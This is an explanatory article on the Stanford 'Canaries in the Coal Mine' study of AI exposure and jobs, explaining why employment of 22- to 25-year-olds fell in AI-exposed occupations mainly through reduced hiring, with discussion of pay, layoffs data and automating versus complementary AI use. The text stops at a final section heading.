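# Why junior workers lost ground first in the Stanford study of AI and jobs

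## The Stanford study and what it found

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have looked for signs that generative AI (software that produces text, computer code or images on request) is changing who gets work. One widely reported study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses American payroll records to track monthly employment by age and occupation. It finds that workers aged 22 to 25 have lost ground in the occupations where AI could do or speed up the most tasks, while experienced workers in those occupations have not.

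Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen work at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. They published the first version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" in August 2025, another that November and the current one on August 12, 2026. The title refers to the canaries that miners carried underground because bad air overcame the birds before it overcame people. The researchers think AI may similarly affect some groups of workers before the rest. They describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators" and caution that the work does not estimate what AI has caused.

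The age difference is puzzling because a 24-year-old software developer and a 45-year-old one have the same occupation, and so the same estimated exposure to AI. If exposure alone eliminated jobs, employment should have fallen in both age groups.

### Payroll records, exposure scores and birthdays

ADP is a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its records for firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The ADP sample consists of the full-time workers under 70 at those firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

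The study tracks a fixed set of firms so that a large employer joining or leaving ADP does not look like a wave of hiring or dismissals. This excludes firms founded after January 2021 and firms that closed. Surviving firms tend to grow faster than firms in general, and employment in the sample has grown faster than in national statistics. The sample also has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and a larger share of workers in AI-exposed occupations than national surveys do. About 30% of the records lack a job title. The researchers fill in missing titles where they can from the same worker's other months, and report that this makes little difference to the results. ADP gives the lab financial support and has the right to review the paper to keep confidential information out.

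Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure AI exposure using ratings that Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. The ratings cover the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database. They are estimates by OpenAI's language model GPT-4 of how susceptible each task is to automation by a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine the task ratings into a score for each occupation and sort the occupations into five groups, the exposure quintiles, from least exposed (1) to most exposed (5).

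Software developers and customer service representatives are both in quintile 5. The men in quintile 1 mostly do manual labor, and the women mostly work in cleaning and health care. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a website that tracks the same trends every month, puts stock clerks in quintile 2 and home health aides in both quintiles 1 and 2. Each quintile holds about a fifth of the occupations, but their shares of workers vary widely. In the dashboard's sample for November 2022, quintile 5 had 38.3% of all employment and quintile 1 had 6.4%.

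An exposure score estimates what AI could do in an occupation, not how much firms actually use it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with five other exposure measures. On each of them, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed quintile while it grew in the least exposed ones. They also ranked occupations by how often people bring the relevant tasks to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found much the same pattern. So the result does not depend on GPT-4's ratings of which tasks it can do easily.

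Experience is harder to measure, so the study uses age as a stand-in. It sorts workers into six bands: 22–25, 26–30, 31–34, 35–40, 41–49, and 50 and over. The youngest band is labeled "early career" and the oldest "senior". A 40-year-old who retrains and starts a first programming job therefore counts as experienced, while a 25-year-old who has answered customers' calls since the age of 18 counts as a beginner. Age probably works best as a measure of experience in occupations that require a degree, since few people enter those before 22, and less well in call centers.

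Because the study uses age to stand in for experience, it counts some beginners as experienced and some experienced workers as beginners. If experience protects workers, these errors should make the measured difference smaller than the true one. But anything else that sets this generation apart, such as schooling disrupted by the COVID-19 pandemic, will also appear as a difference between younger and older workers, just as inexperience does.

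### How the 19% comes about

The study's headline figure is that 19% fewer young people work in AI-exposed occupations than would work there if those occupations had added young workers as fast as the others did. The exposed occupations are those in quintiles 4 and 5 of AI exposure, and the others are those in quintiles 1 to 3.

Suppose there were 100 young workers in each of the two groups in November 2022. By June 2026 the exposed group had fallen by about 11%, to 89. The less-exposed group had grown by about 10%, to 110. Had the exposed group kept pace, it too would have reached 110, so the calculation is:

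0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

Roughly half of that employment gap is a real fall in the number of young people in exposed jobs, and the other half is growth that those jobs missed. Workers can also move between the two groups. A graduate who would once have gone into customer service but becomes a home health aide instead lowers the 89 and raises the 110, which widens the gap from both sides even though that person has a job. Such moves do not fully make up for the loss, according to the study. Quintiles 4 and 5 held about 57% of young workers' employment at the start, so their decline took about 6 percentage points off the age group's total. Growth in the other quintiles offset most of that, leaving young employment 1.9% lower overall.

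The 19% is therefore not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (roughly, "Young people's predicament is more than 'jobs are harder to find'"), warned readers of the Chinese business site Huxiu against that reading. The article then describes the figure as a gap relative to the historical trend, which is also wrong, because the calculation uses no data from before November 2022. The people in the age band also change. Someone who was 22 in November 2022 was 25 or 26 by June 2026, so nearly everyone in the band at the end was new to it. A smaller band means that fewer people in their early twenties hold these jobs now than did then, but we can learn little from it about what happened to the earlier group.

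The 19% doesn't compare young workers with their older colleagues either. The study looks at older workers separately, testing whether exposure makes a similar difference within each age band. One version takes the percentage change in employment in each occupation, gives large occupations more weight, and compares the most exposed quintile with the least exposed. The table gives the difference in percentage points from November 2022 to June 2026, both for firms with ADP records since 2018 and for the larger set with records since 2021.

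| Age band | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −7.4 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −3.2 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Among workers over 30, none of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. For workers in their late twenties, the difference is clear in the set of firms observed since 2021 but too uncertain to support a conclusion in the other set. Whatever separates junior from experienced workers seems to fade over several years of a career rather than end abruptly at age 26.

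### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a series

When the first version of the study came out, Fortune (2025) reported a 13% relative decline for early-career workers in the most exposed jobs, "even after controlling for firm-level shocks." The November 2025 version put the decline at 16%, and the August 2026 figure is 19%. Together, these figures look like a steady increase in the decline, by six percentage points in a year.

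These figures measure different things, though. The 13% and the 16% are within-firm estimates, which compare more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm to remove the effect of shocks to the whole firm. If a bank loses money and freezes all its hiring, for example, the freeze affects its programmers and its security guards alike, so it doesn't change the comparison between them. The 19% has no such adjustment and compares total young employment in two groups of occupations across all the firms in the sample combined.

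Using the new method for both periods, the gap was 15% in the data through July 2025 and 19% in the data through June 2026, an increase of four percentage points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they switched to the simpler figure because it "requires no modeling choices." That is an advantage, particularly since the within-firm estimates changed when they later improved their data processing. But if young people in exposed occupations happen to work at firms that had a bad few years for unrelated reasons, the 19% includes that effect too.

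### The six facts

The authors organize their results as six facts, which in the August 2026 revision run as follows.

1. There is no sign of widespread, economy-wide job displacement. Employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen 19% behind their less-exposed peers, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.
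3. The gap has widened steadily since the authors first described it in August 2025.
4. It comes mainly from reduced hiring of young workers. Separations, meaning any end of a worker's employment at a firm, do not account for it.
5. The declines occur mostly where people have AI carry out tasks for them (automating use). Where people mostly work with AI to refine, learn or check (complementary use), employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.
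6. Firms have adjusted the number of people they employ far more than they have adjusted base pay.

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those in exposed occupations lowers total employment by less than half a percent, and ordinary growth elsewhere easily offsets that.

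The decline among young workers is broad but uneven. About 30% of the occupations in the most exposed quintile still gained young workers over the period, compared with about 60% in the least exposed. Young employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. The lab also reports that since November 2022, employment in that quintile has shrunk by 4.5% a year among young women and 2.5% a year among young men. Young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's in the least exposed quintile, so exposure cannot fully explain the gap between them.

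*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a plain-language summary by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), gives the main reasons for caution. Accounting for education shrinks the gap. Some of the divergence between more and less exposed occupations began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

### Readings since June 2026

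The dashboard includes data from after the paper's last month. The Stanford lab runs it with ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, and last updated it on October 21, 2026. In its notes to that update, the lab writes that the declines for early-career workers in exposed occupations "not only persist, but deepen."

In *Canaries Dashboard*, Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports that July employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th month of contraction in a row. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. These figures are twelve-month changes in a sample whose five-year window moves forward every month, so they shouldn't be read as a continuation of the series that went from 15% to 19%.

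Among 26 to 30-year-olds, the next age band up, employment in July was down 2.1% from a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and up 1.8% in the least exposed. The 3.9-point difference was larger than the 3-point difference for the youngest band. One month is weak evidence, but the lab also sees muted signs of the same pattern up to age 34. Part of this may be due to aging. A 24-year-old whom no firm hired in 2023 is 27 in 2026, and is now missing from the older band's employment count. A few years of experience may also protect workers less than they used to.

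The two partners describe the dashboard slightly differently. In *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, Richardson introduced it as "the first career-focused measure of AI's impact on the labor market." In its notes, the lab claims only that the dashboard measures a correlation between exposure and employment, not a causal link. The data support only the lab's more careful wording.

### How writers explained the age difference

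Headlines have often gone further than the study. *‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a profile of Brynjolfsson, ran in Fortune in June 2026 under a headline about an "AI entry-level jobs crisis." Politis, a Cypriot news outlet, covered the August revision under the headline *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*, which also presents as a finding what the study leaves open.

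The fullest explanation in the August coverage of why young workers fare worse comes from 冷眸 in Huxiu, who starts from what each kind of worker is worth to a firm. Experienced employees know why a system runs as it does, what a client really cares about and where a procedure tends to go wrong, and replacing all that knowledge at once would be expensive. New employees don't have it yet. Firms hired them largely to look things up, write first drafts, run tests, fill in spreadsheets and answer standard questions, and AI now does much of that work. The effect can appear without anyone losing a job, because a firm that had planned to hire five people may hire three, or leave a junior vacancy open.

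According to 冷眸, beginners also learned from such work. Junior programmers learned how a system fits together by fixing its bugs, and young editors learned which facts to trust by having drafts sent back. If AI takes over these small tasks, beginners lose that practice. Politis raises a similar worry, that young people will find it harder to build the experience later jobs demand.

Payroll records cannot confirm this story, though it is persuasive and fits the pattern of reduced hiring. They contain ages, job titles and salaries, but do not show who wrote the first draft. The five hires that became three are 冷眸's illustration and do not come from an actual firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a similar idea only as a possibility. They suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" for which firms used to hire beginners, and making experienced staff more productive.

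The study and its readers have offered half a dozen explanations. Several could be true at once, since the one about hiring explains how the gap opens and the rest explain why.

- **Reduced hiring:** a firm that stops recruiting shrinks at the young end first, because its older staff already have their jobs.
- **Type of AI use:** AI replaces work that beginners do and assists with work that experienced people do.
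- **Routine tasks:** junior jobs contain more of the small, checkable tasks that AI handles well.
- **Codified and tacit knowledge:** AI reproduces what textbooks and manuals teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and is worse at what people learn through practice.
- **The cost of training:** beginners used to pay for their own training by doing simple work, and the bargain fails if AI does that work more cheaply.
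- **Causes other than AI:** higher interest rates, the end of a pandemic hiring boom, disrupted schooling or remote work may have hurt young people in these same occupations.

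## Fewer young hires, not more dismissals or lower pay

The 11% fall in young employment in exposed occupations could mean that firms dismissed junior programmers and call-center agents, or that they kept the ones they had and hired fewer new ones. Payroll records can show which happened, because they list each firm's staff every month.

### How the study counts hires and separations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker is on a firm's payroll in one month but was not there the month before, and a separation when a worker was there the month before but is now gone. They calculate a group's hiring rate by dividing its hires over twelve months by its size at the start of that period, and calculate the separation rate the same way. If firms employed 1,000 young people in the most exposed quintile one January and hired 400 over the following year, the hiring rate would be 40%.

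By 2022, hiring and separation rates had largely recovered from the pandemic. Since then, both have fallen at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one. If firms were pushing juniors out of exposed jobs, we would expect the opposite. But a gap in hiring rates opened after 2022 between young workers in more exposed and less exposed jobs. So in this study, young workers lost ground in exposed jobs mostly because firms hired fewer of them.

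The size of a group also changes when people age into or out of it, or switch to an occupation in another quintile. The researchers measured both, and neither changed enough to explain the employment gap.

Other data support this. Atkinson and Yamco, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that young employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer people moved directly into jobs from outside the workforce, rather than because of layoffs or because unemployed people had more trouble finding work. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) also attributes the early-career decline mainly to fewer hires.

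But the separation figures combine dismissals with resignations and retirements, so they can hide a rise in dismissals when fewer people resign, as happens when other jobs are scarce. For example, if yearly resignations fell from 25 to 18 per 100 young workers while dismissals rose from 5 to 8, the separation rate would fall from 30% to 26%. The study therefore shows that total departures did not cause the gap, but it can't show that dismissals stayed flat.

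The researchers caution that hiring and separations affect each other. A firm that loses fewer people has fewer vacancies to fill, so some of the fall in hiring may result from the fall in resignations.

### Why a hiring slowdown reaches the young first

The simplest explanation of the age pattern is based on turnover and requires no theory of what AI does well. A young group needs constant hiring to stay the same size, because many people in their early twenties change jobs and others age out of the group. The 22–25 band covers four years, so if ages are spread evenly, about a quarter of its members turn 26 each year.

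A hypothetical firm has 1,000 juniors and 1,000 seniors. Each year 30% of the juniors and 10% of the seniors leave, and the firm has replaced them all by hiring 300 juniors and 100 seniors. It then cuts hiring by 13.3% in both groups, to 260 juniors and about 87 seniors a year, without dismissing anyone.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one year | 960 | 987 |
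| After two years | 932 | 975 |
| After three years | 912 | 964 |

After three years the firm has 8.8% fewer juniors and 3.6% fewer seniors, although it cut hiring by the same proportion for both. If the cut lasted indefinitely, each group would eventually be 13.3% smaller, but the juniors would get there much sooner.

In the ADP sample, however, the number of 35 to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10% from November 2022 to June 2026, while the number of young workers fell. A general slowdown could still produce a similar pattern if fewer people also left their jobs. If the share leaving the imaginary firm drops by three percentage points in each group, to 27% of juniors and 7% of seniors, then after three years the firm has 4.7% more seniors but still has 2.3% fewer juniors.

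The example also shows that a recovering hiring rate can be misleading, since it may only mean that the group has shrunk. In the original version, the firm hires 260 juniors every year. They make up 26% of the group in the first year and 28.5% by the fourth, and the rate eventually returns to 30% with no increase in hiring.

A uniform hiring slowdown alone cannot explain the employment gap between exposed and less-exposed occupations, because it would reduce the number of young cleaners as well as young accountants. Either hiring must have slowed more in exposed jobs, or young people in those jobs must depend on new hiring even more than other young people do.

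### The "low-hire, low-fire" market

By October 2025, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and others were describing a "low hire, low-fire" environment, in which firms recruit little and dismiss little, according to Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025). Older people struggled in it too. Over a quarter of unemployed Americans had been without a job for more than half a year, the highest share since the mid-2010s apart from the pandemic years.

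William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) that this kind of market accounts for most of young people's trouble. Job openings have fallen since April 2023, while layoffs have stayed low by historical standards. Firms are keeping the workers they have, which economists call worker hoarding, and are cautious about adding more. This protects people who already have jobs, but people aged 18 to 24 mostly depend on new openings. As a result, the share of them in work has dropped substantially, while the share of people aged 25 to 64 in work has barely changed.

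A version of this argument could also explain the employment gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start at 22 or later. A home health aide may have started at 19 and already have a job at 22, whereas a graduate accountant of the same age still needs to be hired. If all firms cut hiring equally, the number of accountants aged 22 to 25 would fall more than the number of home health aides that age, even if AI had no effect.

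Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. There, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed, and the difference extended to workers as old as 30. This is a good answer because, if late entry into graduate jobs were producing the gap, it should be small where few workers have degrees.

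They also find a similar pattern among workers aged 18 to 21, whose hiring rates normally differ less between more and less exposed jobs. This is weaker support for their reply, because the group is smaller and its employment fluctuates more. Finally, they argue that firms now hire too few young workers in exposed jobs to maintain the group's size, which is not true of other workers, but this nearly restates the finding that the group shrank.

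The replies make it unlikely that the gap is due only to the age at which graduates start work. But hiring may still have slowed more in exposed occupations for some other reason, such as higher interest rates. The general slowdown may also have played a part, since hiring rates fell in the least exposed occupations too.

Rodgers and Kassens themselves attribute some of the decline in young people's employment to AI. Their St. Louis Fed paper, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), uses a national household survey to relate young people's employment to five factors: total job openings, demand for AI-related jobs, manufacturing employment, the foreign-born population and women's federal employment. The share of 18 to 24-year-olds who were employed fell by 2.24 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. Fewer job openings accounted for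 the largest part of the fall, and rising demand for AI-related jobs accounted for about 45% of it, or roughly one percentage point.

For the 45% figure, Rodgers and Kassens counted a job as AI-related if the advertisement asked for AI skills, such as experience with machine learning. They did not measure whether firms were using AI to do junior work. They interpret such advertisements as raising the bar for beginners. The calculation also fits some groups poorly. Among recent college graduates, the share in work fell by 3.23 points, but the five factors together predict a fall of only about 1.1, partly because manufacturing's decline supposedly raised graduate employment by 2.22 points.

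Rodgers and Kassens may also be attributing some effects of AI to the business cycle. When a firm doesn't advertise a junior job because software now does the work, their calculation counts the missing vacancy as weak overall demand. We can't tell from their data how much of the effect they attribute to the cycle is due to AI.

### Why firms cut hiring before staff

A firm that needs less junior work can often shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. If 30% of juniors and 10% of seniors leave each year, the firm can cut its junior staff by 30% in one year this way, but the same percentage cut in senior staff would take much longer.

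Dismissing workers is more expensive than hiring fewer. The firm may owe severance pay, and it loses people who know its systems and customers, along with the money it spent training them. Remaining colleagues may work less willingly or look for other jobs. US law also requires employers to file public notice of many large layoffs, but not of decisions to hire fewer people. And if AI turns out to be less useful than managers hoped, firms can resume hiring more easily than they can win back people they dismissed.

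These are sensible reasons, but the labor-market studies mostly record what firms did and do not measure how much each one influenced the decision. The closest thing to direct testimony comes from personnel executives, whose views Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal report in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The executives see AI's effect more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, particularly where AI can automate many of a role's tasks. Their account supports the view that firms cut hiring before they turn to layoffs, but it does not establish whether severance, lost know-how or morale is the reason.

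A study published in November 2026 found signs that employers across the country were avoiding hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs* for Axios, reported that researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US compared white-collar employment with its growth path from 2005 to 2019. If that growth had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual total of about 31.9 million. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

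The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. It also covers workers of all ages, so it does little by itself to explain why the young fared worse. The researchers also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. But they caution that AI may not fully explain the missing jobs, and name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

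### Layoffs in California

Some evidence does not fit the explanation that only hiring fell. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) studied people who lost a job through no fault of their own and applied for benefits. These claims mostly exclude resignations, so they measure layoffs more closely than the separations in the ADP sample do. Applicants select their previous occupation from a list, so the researchers could match claims to the AI exposure ratings used in the Stanford study. They labeled the top quarter of scores as high exposure.

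The researchers found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. They describe these occupations' share of claims as broadly stable, at 30.3% in 2023–25 compared with 27.8% in 2017–19.

Unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations did rise in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, they rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still at about 16,000 in May 2026. They also rose by over 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area and were elevated in technology-heavy industries. Hyman and colleagues conclude that smaller workforces in exposed occupations reflect layoffs as well as slower hiring, especially among graduates and in technology.

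To check that their data could detect AI-related layoffs, the researchers examined six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Workers from these firms had been filing around 100 unemployment claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people from highly exposed occupations, and about 58% of the affected employees applied for benefits within ten weeks. The statewide figures would therefore probably have picked up a large wave of similar layoffs, but they could easily miss a small one.

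The timing of the first rise in claims makes AI a doubtful cause. The typical AI exposure of Bay Area claims started to climb several months before ChatGPT came out, and claims peaked in mid-2023, when technology firms were still reversing their pandemic hiring. The researchers accept that the early increase probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic. They find the high levels in 2025 and 2026 harder to explain that way, but they have no information on which firms were using AI.

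Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal note that both industry leaders and labor economists are skeptical when firms blame AI for layoffs. Some firms appear to be freeing up money for AI investment or cutting staff they hired during the pandemic. A firm can therefore blame AI for a layoff that funds its AI investment, even if no software yet does the former employee's work.

The California figures also do not show that layoffs hit juniors hardest. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among younger workers from exposed occupations. They add that young people are less likely to claim, because some don't know about the benefits and others have not worked long enough to qualify. Some dismissed juniors may therefore be missing, so we cannot determine from the data whether firms dismissed juniors more often than others. The findings do give reason to doubt that experienced graduates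 in exposed jobs are safe.

### Pay has barely moved

Economists usually expect pay to fall along with employment when firms want fewer workers of a certain kind. They expect pay to rise when fewer people want the work, because firms compete for those who remain. Changes in pay can therefore help show which of these reduced young workers' employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in inflation-adjusted base pay trends by age or AI exposure. But averages can hide changes in pay. If a firm stops hiring 22-year-olds, its remaining young staff are older and better paid on average, so average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and people who had just joined one.

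Among workers who stayed, both young and older, base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure, while starting pay for older new hires rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. All these differences were small compared with the divergence of roughly 20 percentage points in young workers' employment.

Steady starting pay is mild evidence against young people having stopped applying, since a shortage of applicants should have raised pay. Software development is a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for 22- to 25-year-old developers than for older ones, although the difference later narrowed. Firms may have stopped hiring lower-paid junior engineers, which would raise average pay for the age group, or fewer young engineers may have been available.

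Base pay also leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares, which tend to be largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI. A software firm could offer new graduates the same salary as before with half as many shares, and the study would record no change. Tucker found in the Census data, which cover industries rather than occupations, that early-career earnings growth slowed slightly where exposure was highest.

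One explanation for flat pay comes from *Expertise*, a 2025 paper by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Autor and Thompson describe a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. A bookkeeper, for example, might spend half the day copying figures and the other half deciding how to treat unusual transactions. If software takes over the copying, only the work that needs judgment is left. Fewer people can do that job, and a firm needs fewer of them, so employment falls and pay rises.

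If software instead makes the difficult decisions and leaves the copying to people, almost anyone can do the job, so pay falls and employment can grow. Two occupations in which AI can do half the tasks have similar exposure scores, even if it does the easy half in one and the hard half in the other.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing both kinds of tasks, so that the effects on pay cancel out. This is possible, but flat pay is weak support for it, because we would also see flat pay if AI had no effect on pay. If the two effects were balancing each other, they should also have pulled employment in opposite directions, but employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell a good deal. To test the idea, we would need to know which tasks AI has taken over in each occupation.

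Their alternative explanation is that pay adjusts slowly. Employers seldom cut salaries, and Hazell and Taska's *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (2025), which they cite, extends the point to starting pay. A firm that will not offer beginners less may hire fewer of them instead, which would fit both the drop in hiring and the steady pay. But inflation reduces real pay over time when a firm leaves salaries unchanged, so if slow adjustment is the reason, real starting pay for young people in exposed jobs should eventually lag. By June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, it had not clearly done so.

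## AI that does the task and AI that helps the worker

An AI exposure score is high both for tasks that AI could take over and for tasks that it could only help a person do faster. If software answers customers' emails by itself, a firm needs fewer people to answer them, but a firm may want to hire more engineers if software makes each one more valuable by helping them find faults sooner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked at how people use AI in each occupation, to see whether young workers lost ground wherever people use it or mainly where people use it to get tasks done with little human effort.

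### Automating and complementary use

AI use is automating when AI carries out the task and complementary when a person works with it. This distinction comes from an older one in economics, between technology that substitutes for labor by taking over work that people did and technology that complements labor by making people's work more valuable.

Earlier versions of the Stanford study called complementary use "augmenting", following Anthropic, which labels the two types of use "automative" and "augmentative". The August 2026 revision drops the word because economists who study growth use "labor-augmenting" as a formal term for technology that multiplies the amount of effective labor. Suppose software lets every accountant do the work of two. A firm with 100 accountants then has as much effective labor as 200 supplied before, so the technology is labor-augmenting. But if the firm has no extra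 accounts to prepare, it now needs only 50 of them. The researchers want to examine whether AI makes people's work more valuable, and "complementary" is a better name for that.

### From a conversation to a score

The study takes its usage data from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on what people do with Claude. The index's method comes from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which used Claude to sort a million conversations from one week in December 2024 into five patterns, according to what the user was doing.

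| Pattern | Type of use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automating | A user asks Claude to format a technical document. |
| Feedback loop | Automating | A user asks Claude to fix a script, then pastes in each new error message. |
| Task iteration | Complementary | A user asks for a draft marketing strategy, then tells Claude to add concrete metrics. |
| Learning | Complementary | A user asks how neural networks work. |
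| Validation | Complementary | A user asks Claude to check a database query that the user wrote. |

In a feedback loop, the user mostly reports what happened when the code ran, while in a task iteration, the user judges the draft and decides what to change. Both can go back and forth many times.

Claude could also answer that none of the patterns fit, and the researchers told it to do so liberally. They counted 57% of use as complementary and 43% as automating. People who checked 150 of Claude's classifications agreed with 90.7% of them.

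Claude also matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, the database behind the exposure scores, to link the conversations to occupations. O*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for Claude to consider at once, so Claude chose one of 12 broad groups, then a narrower group within it, and finally a single task. Human checkers found the final choice acceptable in 86% of cases. The researchers discarded tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users, and divided each shared task's conversations equally among the occupations that share it.

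For example, imagine an occupation with two tasks, drafting letters and checking contracts. People held 300 conversations about drafting letters, 60% of them automating and 30% complementary. They held 200 about checking contracts, 20% of them automating and 70% complementary, but a second occupation shares this task, so only 100 count here. The occupation's scores are then:

Automating: (180 + 20) / 400 = 50%

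Complementary: (90 + 70) / 400 = 40%

The other 10% of conversations fit neither type, so the two scores don't have to add up to 100%. An occupation can be low on both, as supervisors of production workers are.

### Where young employment fell

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in the group of occupations with the highest automating scores. They find no such pattern for complementary scores, and the group that scores highest on that measure has had some of the fastest growth in employment of young workers. This is the fifth of the study's six facts.

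However, occupations with high automating scores also tend to be those where people use Claude most, so the decline might reflect heavy use of any kind. The researchers therefore ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The outcome is the percentage change in an occupation's employment from November 2022 to June 2026, and the factors are its automating score, complementary score and overall use of Claude. They ran the regression separately for each age band, across more than 600 occupations, and gave large occupations more weight.

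The regression measures occupations' scores in standard deviations, which describe how widely the scores spread around the average. For the youngest band, the coefficient on automating use is −0.098. This means that if two occupations have the same complementary score and the same overall use of Claude, but one has an automating score one standard deviation higher, the regression predicts that young employment growth is 9.8 percentage points lower in that occupation. For example, if young employment grew by 3% in the occupation with the lower score, the regression predicts that it fell by about 7% in the other.

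The table gives these differences in percentage points. The researchers used the Index's March 2025 release for their main results, then repeated the analysis with data pooled from the releases they date to September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

| Age band | Automating, March 2025 | Automating, later releases | Complementary, March 2025 | Complementary, later releases |
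|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | −8.4* | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | −4.1* | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8* | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4* | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4* |

Using AI to automate tasks is associated with much lower employment growth among the youngest workers, somewhat lower growth among those in their late twenties, and hardly any difference among those over 40. Later data releases give nearly the same result, which is reassuring because they should be closer to what firms automate. They also cover use through Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The March 2025 release covers only individuals' conversations on Claude's website, not those of business customers.

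Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their "most direct evidence on mechanism." In their summary of the revision, they add that explanations based only on interest rates, education or remote work would not naturally predict it. That is fair, but the regression does not hold education constant, and accounting for education shrinks the study's main result.

The evidence on complementary use is weaker. Employment of workers in their forties grew faster where complementary use was more common, and the estimate is 2.4 points in both data sets. For workers under 41, no estimate is distinguishable from zero, and most change sign between the two data sets. The researchers describe the pattern in the later releases as mixed.

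The data show a gain from complementary use for workers in their forties and no clear gain for the youngest band, but they don't establish that the older workers benefit more. The March 2025 estimate for the youngest band is consistent with anything from about −2.5 to +5.7 points, a range that includes the 2.4 points estimated for workers in their forties. For automating use, by contrast, the range for the youngest band is about −13 to −6 points, far below the estimates for workers over 40.

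One result for workers aged 50 and over fits poorly with the idea that AI is simply good for experienced workers. In the March 2025 data, heavier overall use of Claude was associated with 3.7 points lower employment growth in this group, more than the 1.5 points they seemed to gain from complementary use. The later releases give an even larger estimate, but it is too imprecise to be very informative.

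Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to group states by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states with the lightest use. This links the decline to actual AI use as well as to what AI could do. But the comparison does not separate use that automates work from use that complements it, and states that took up AI early probably differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

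### The same score at 23 and 45

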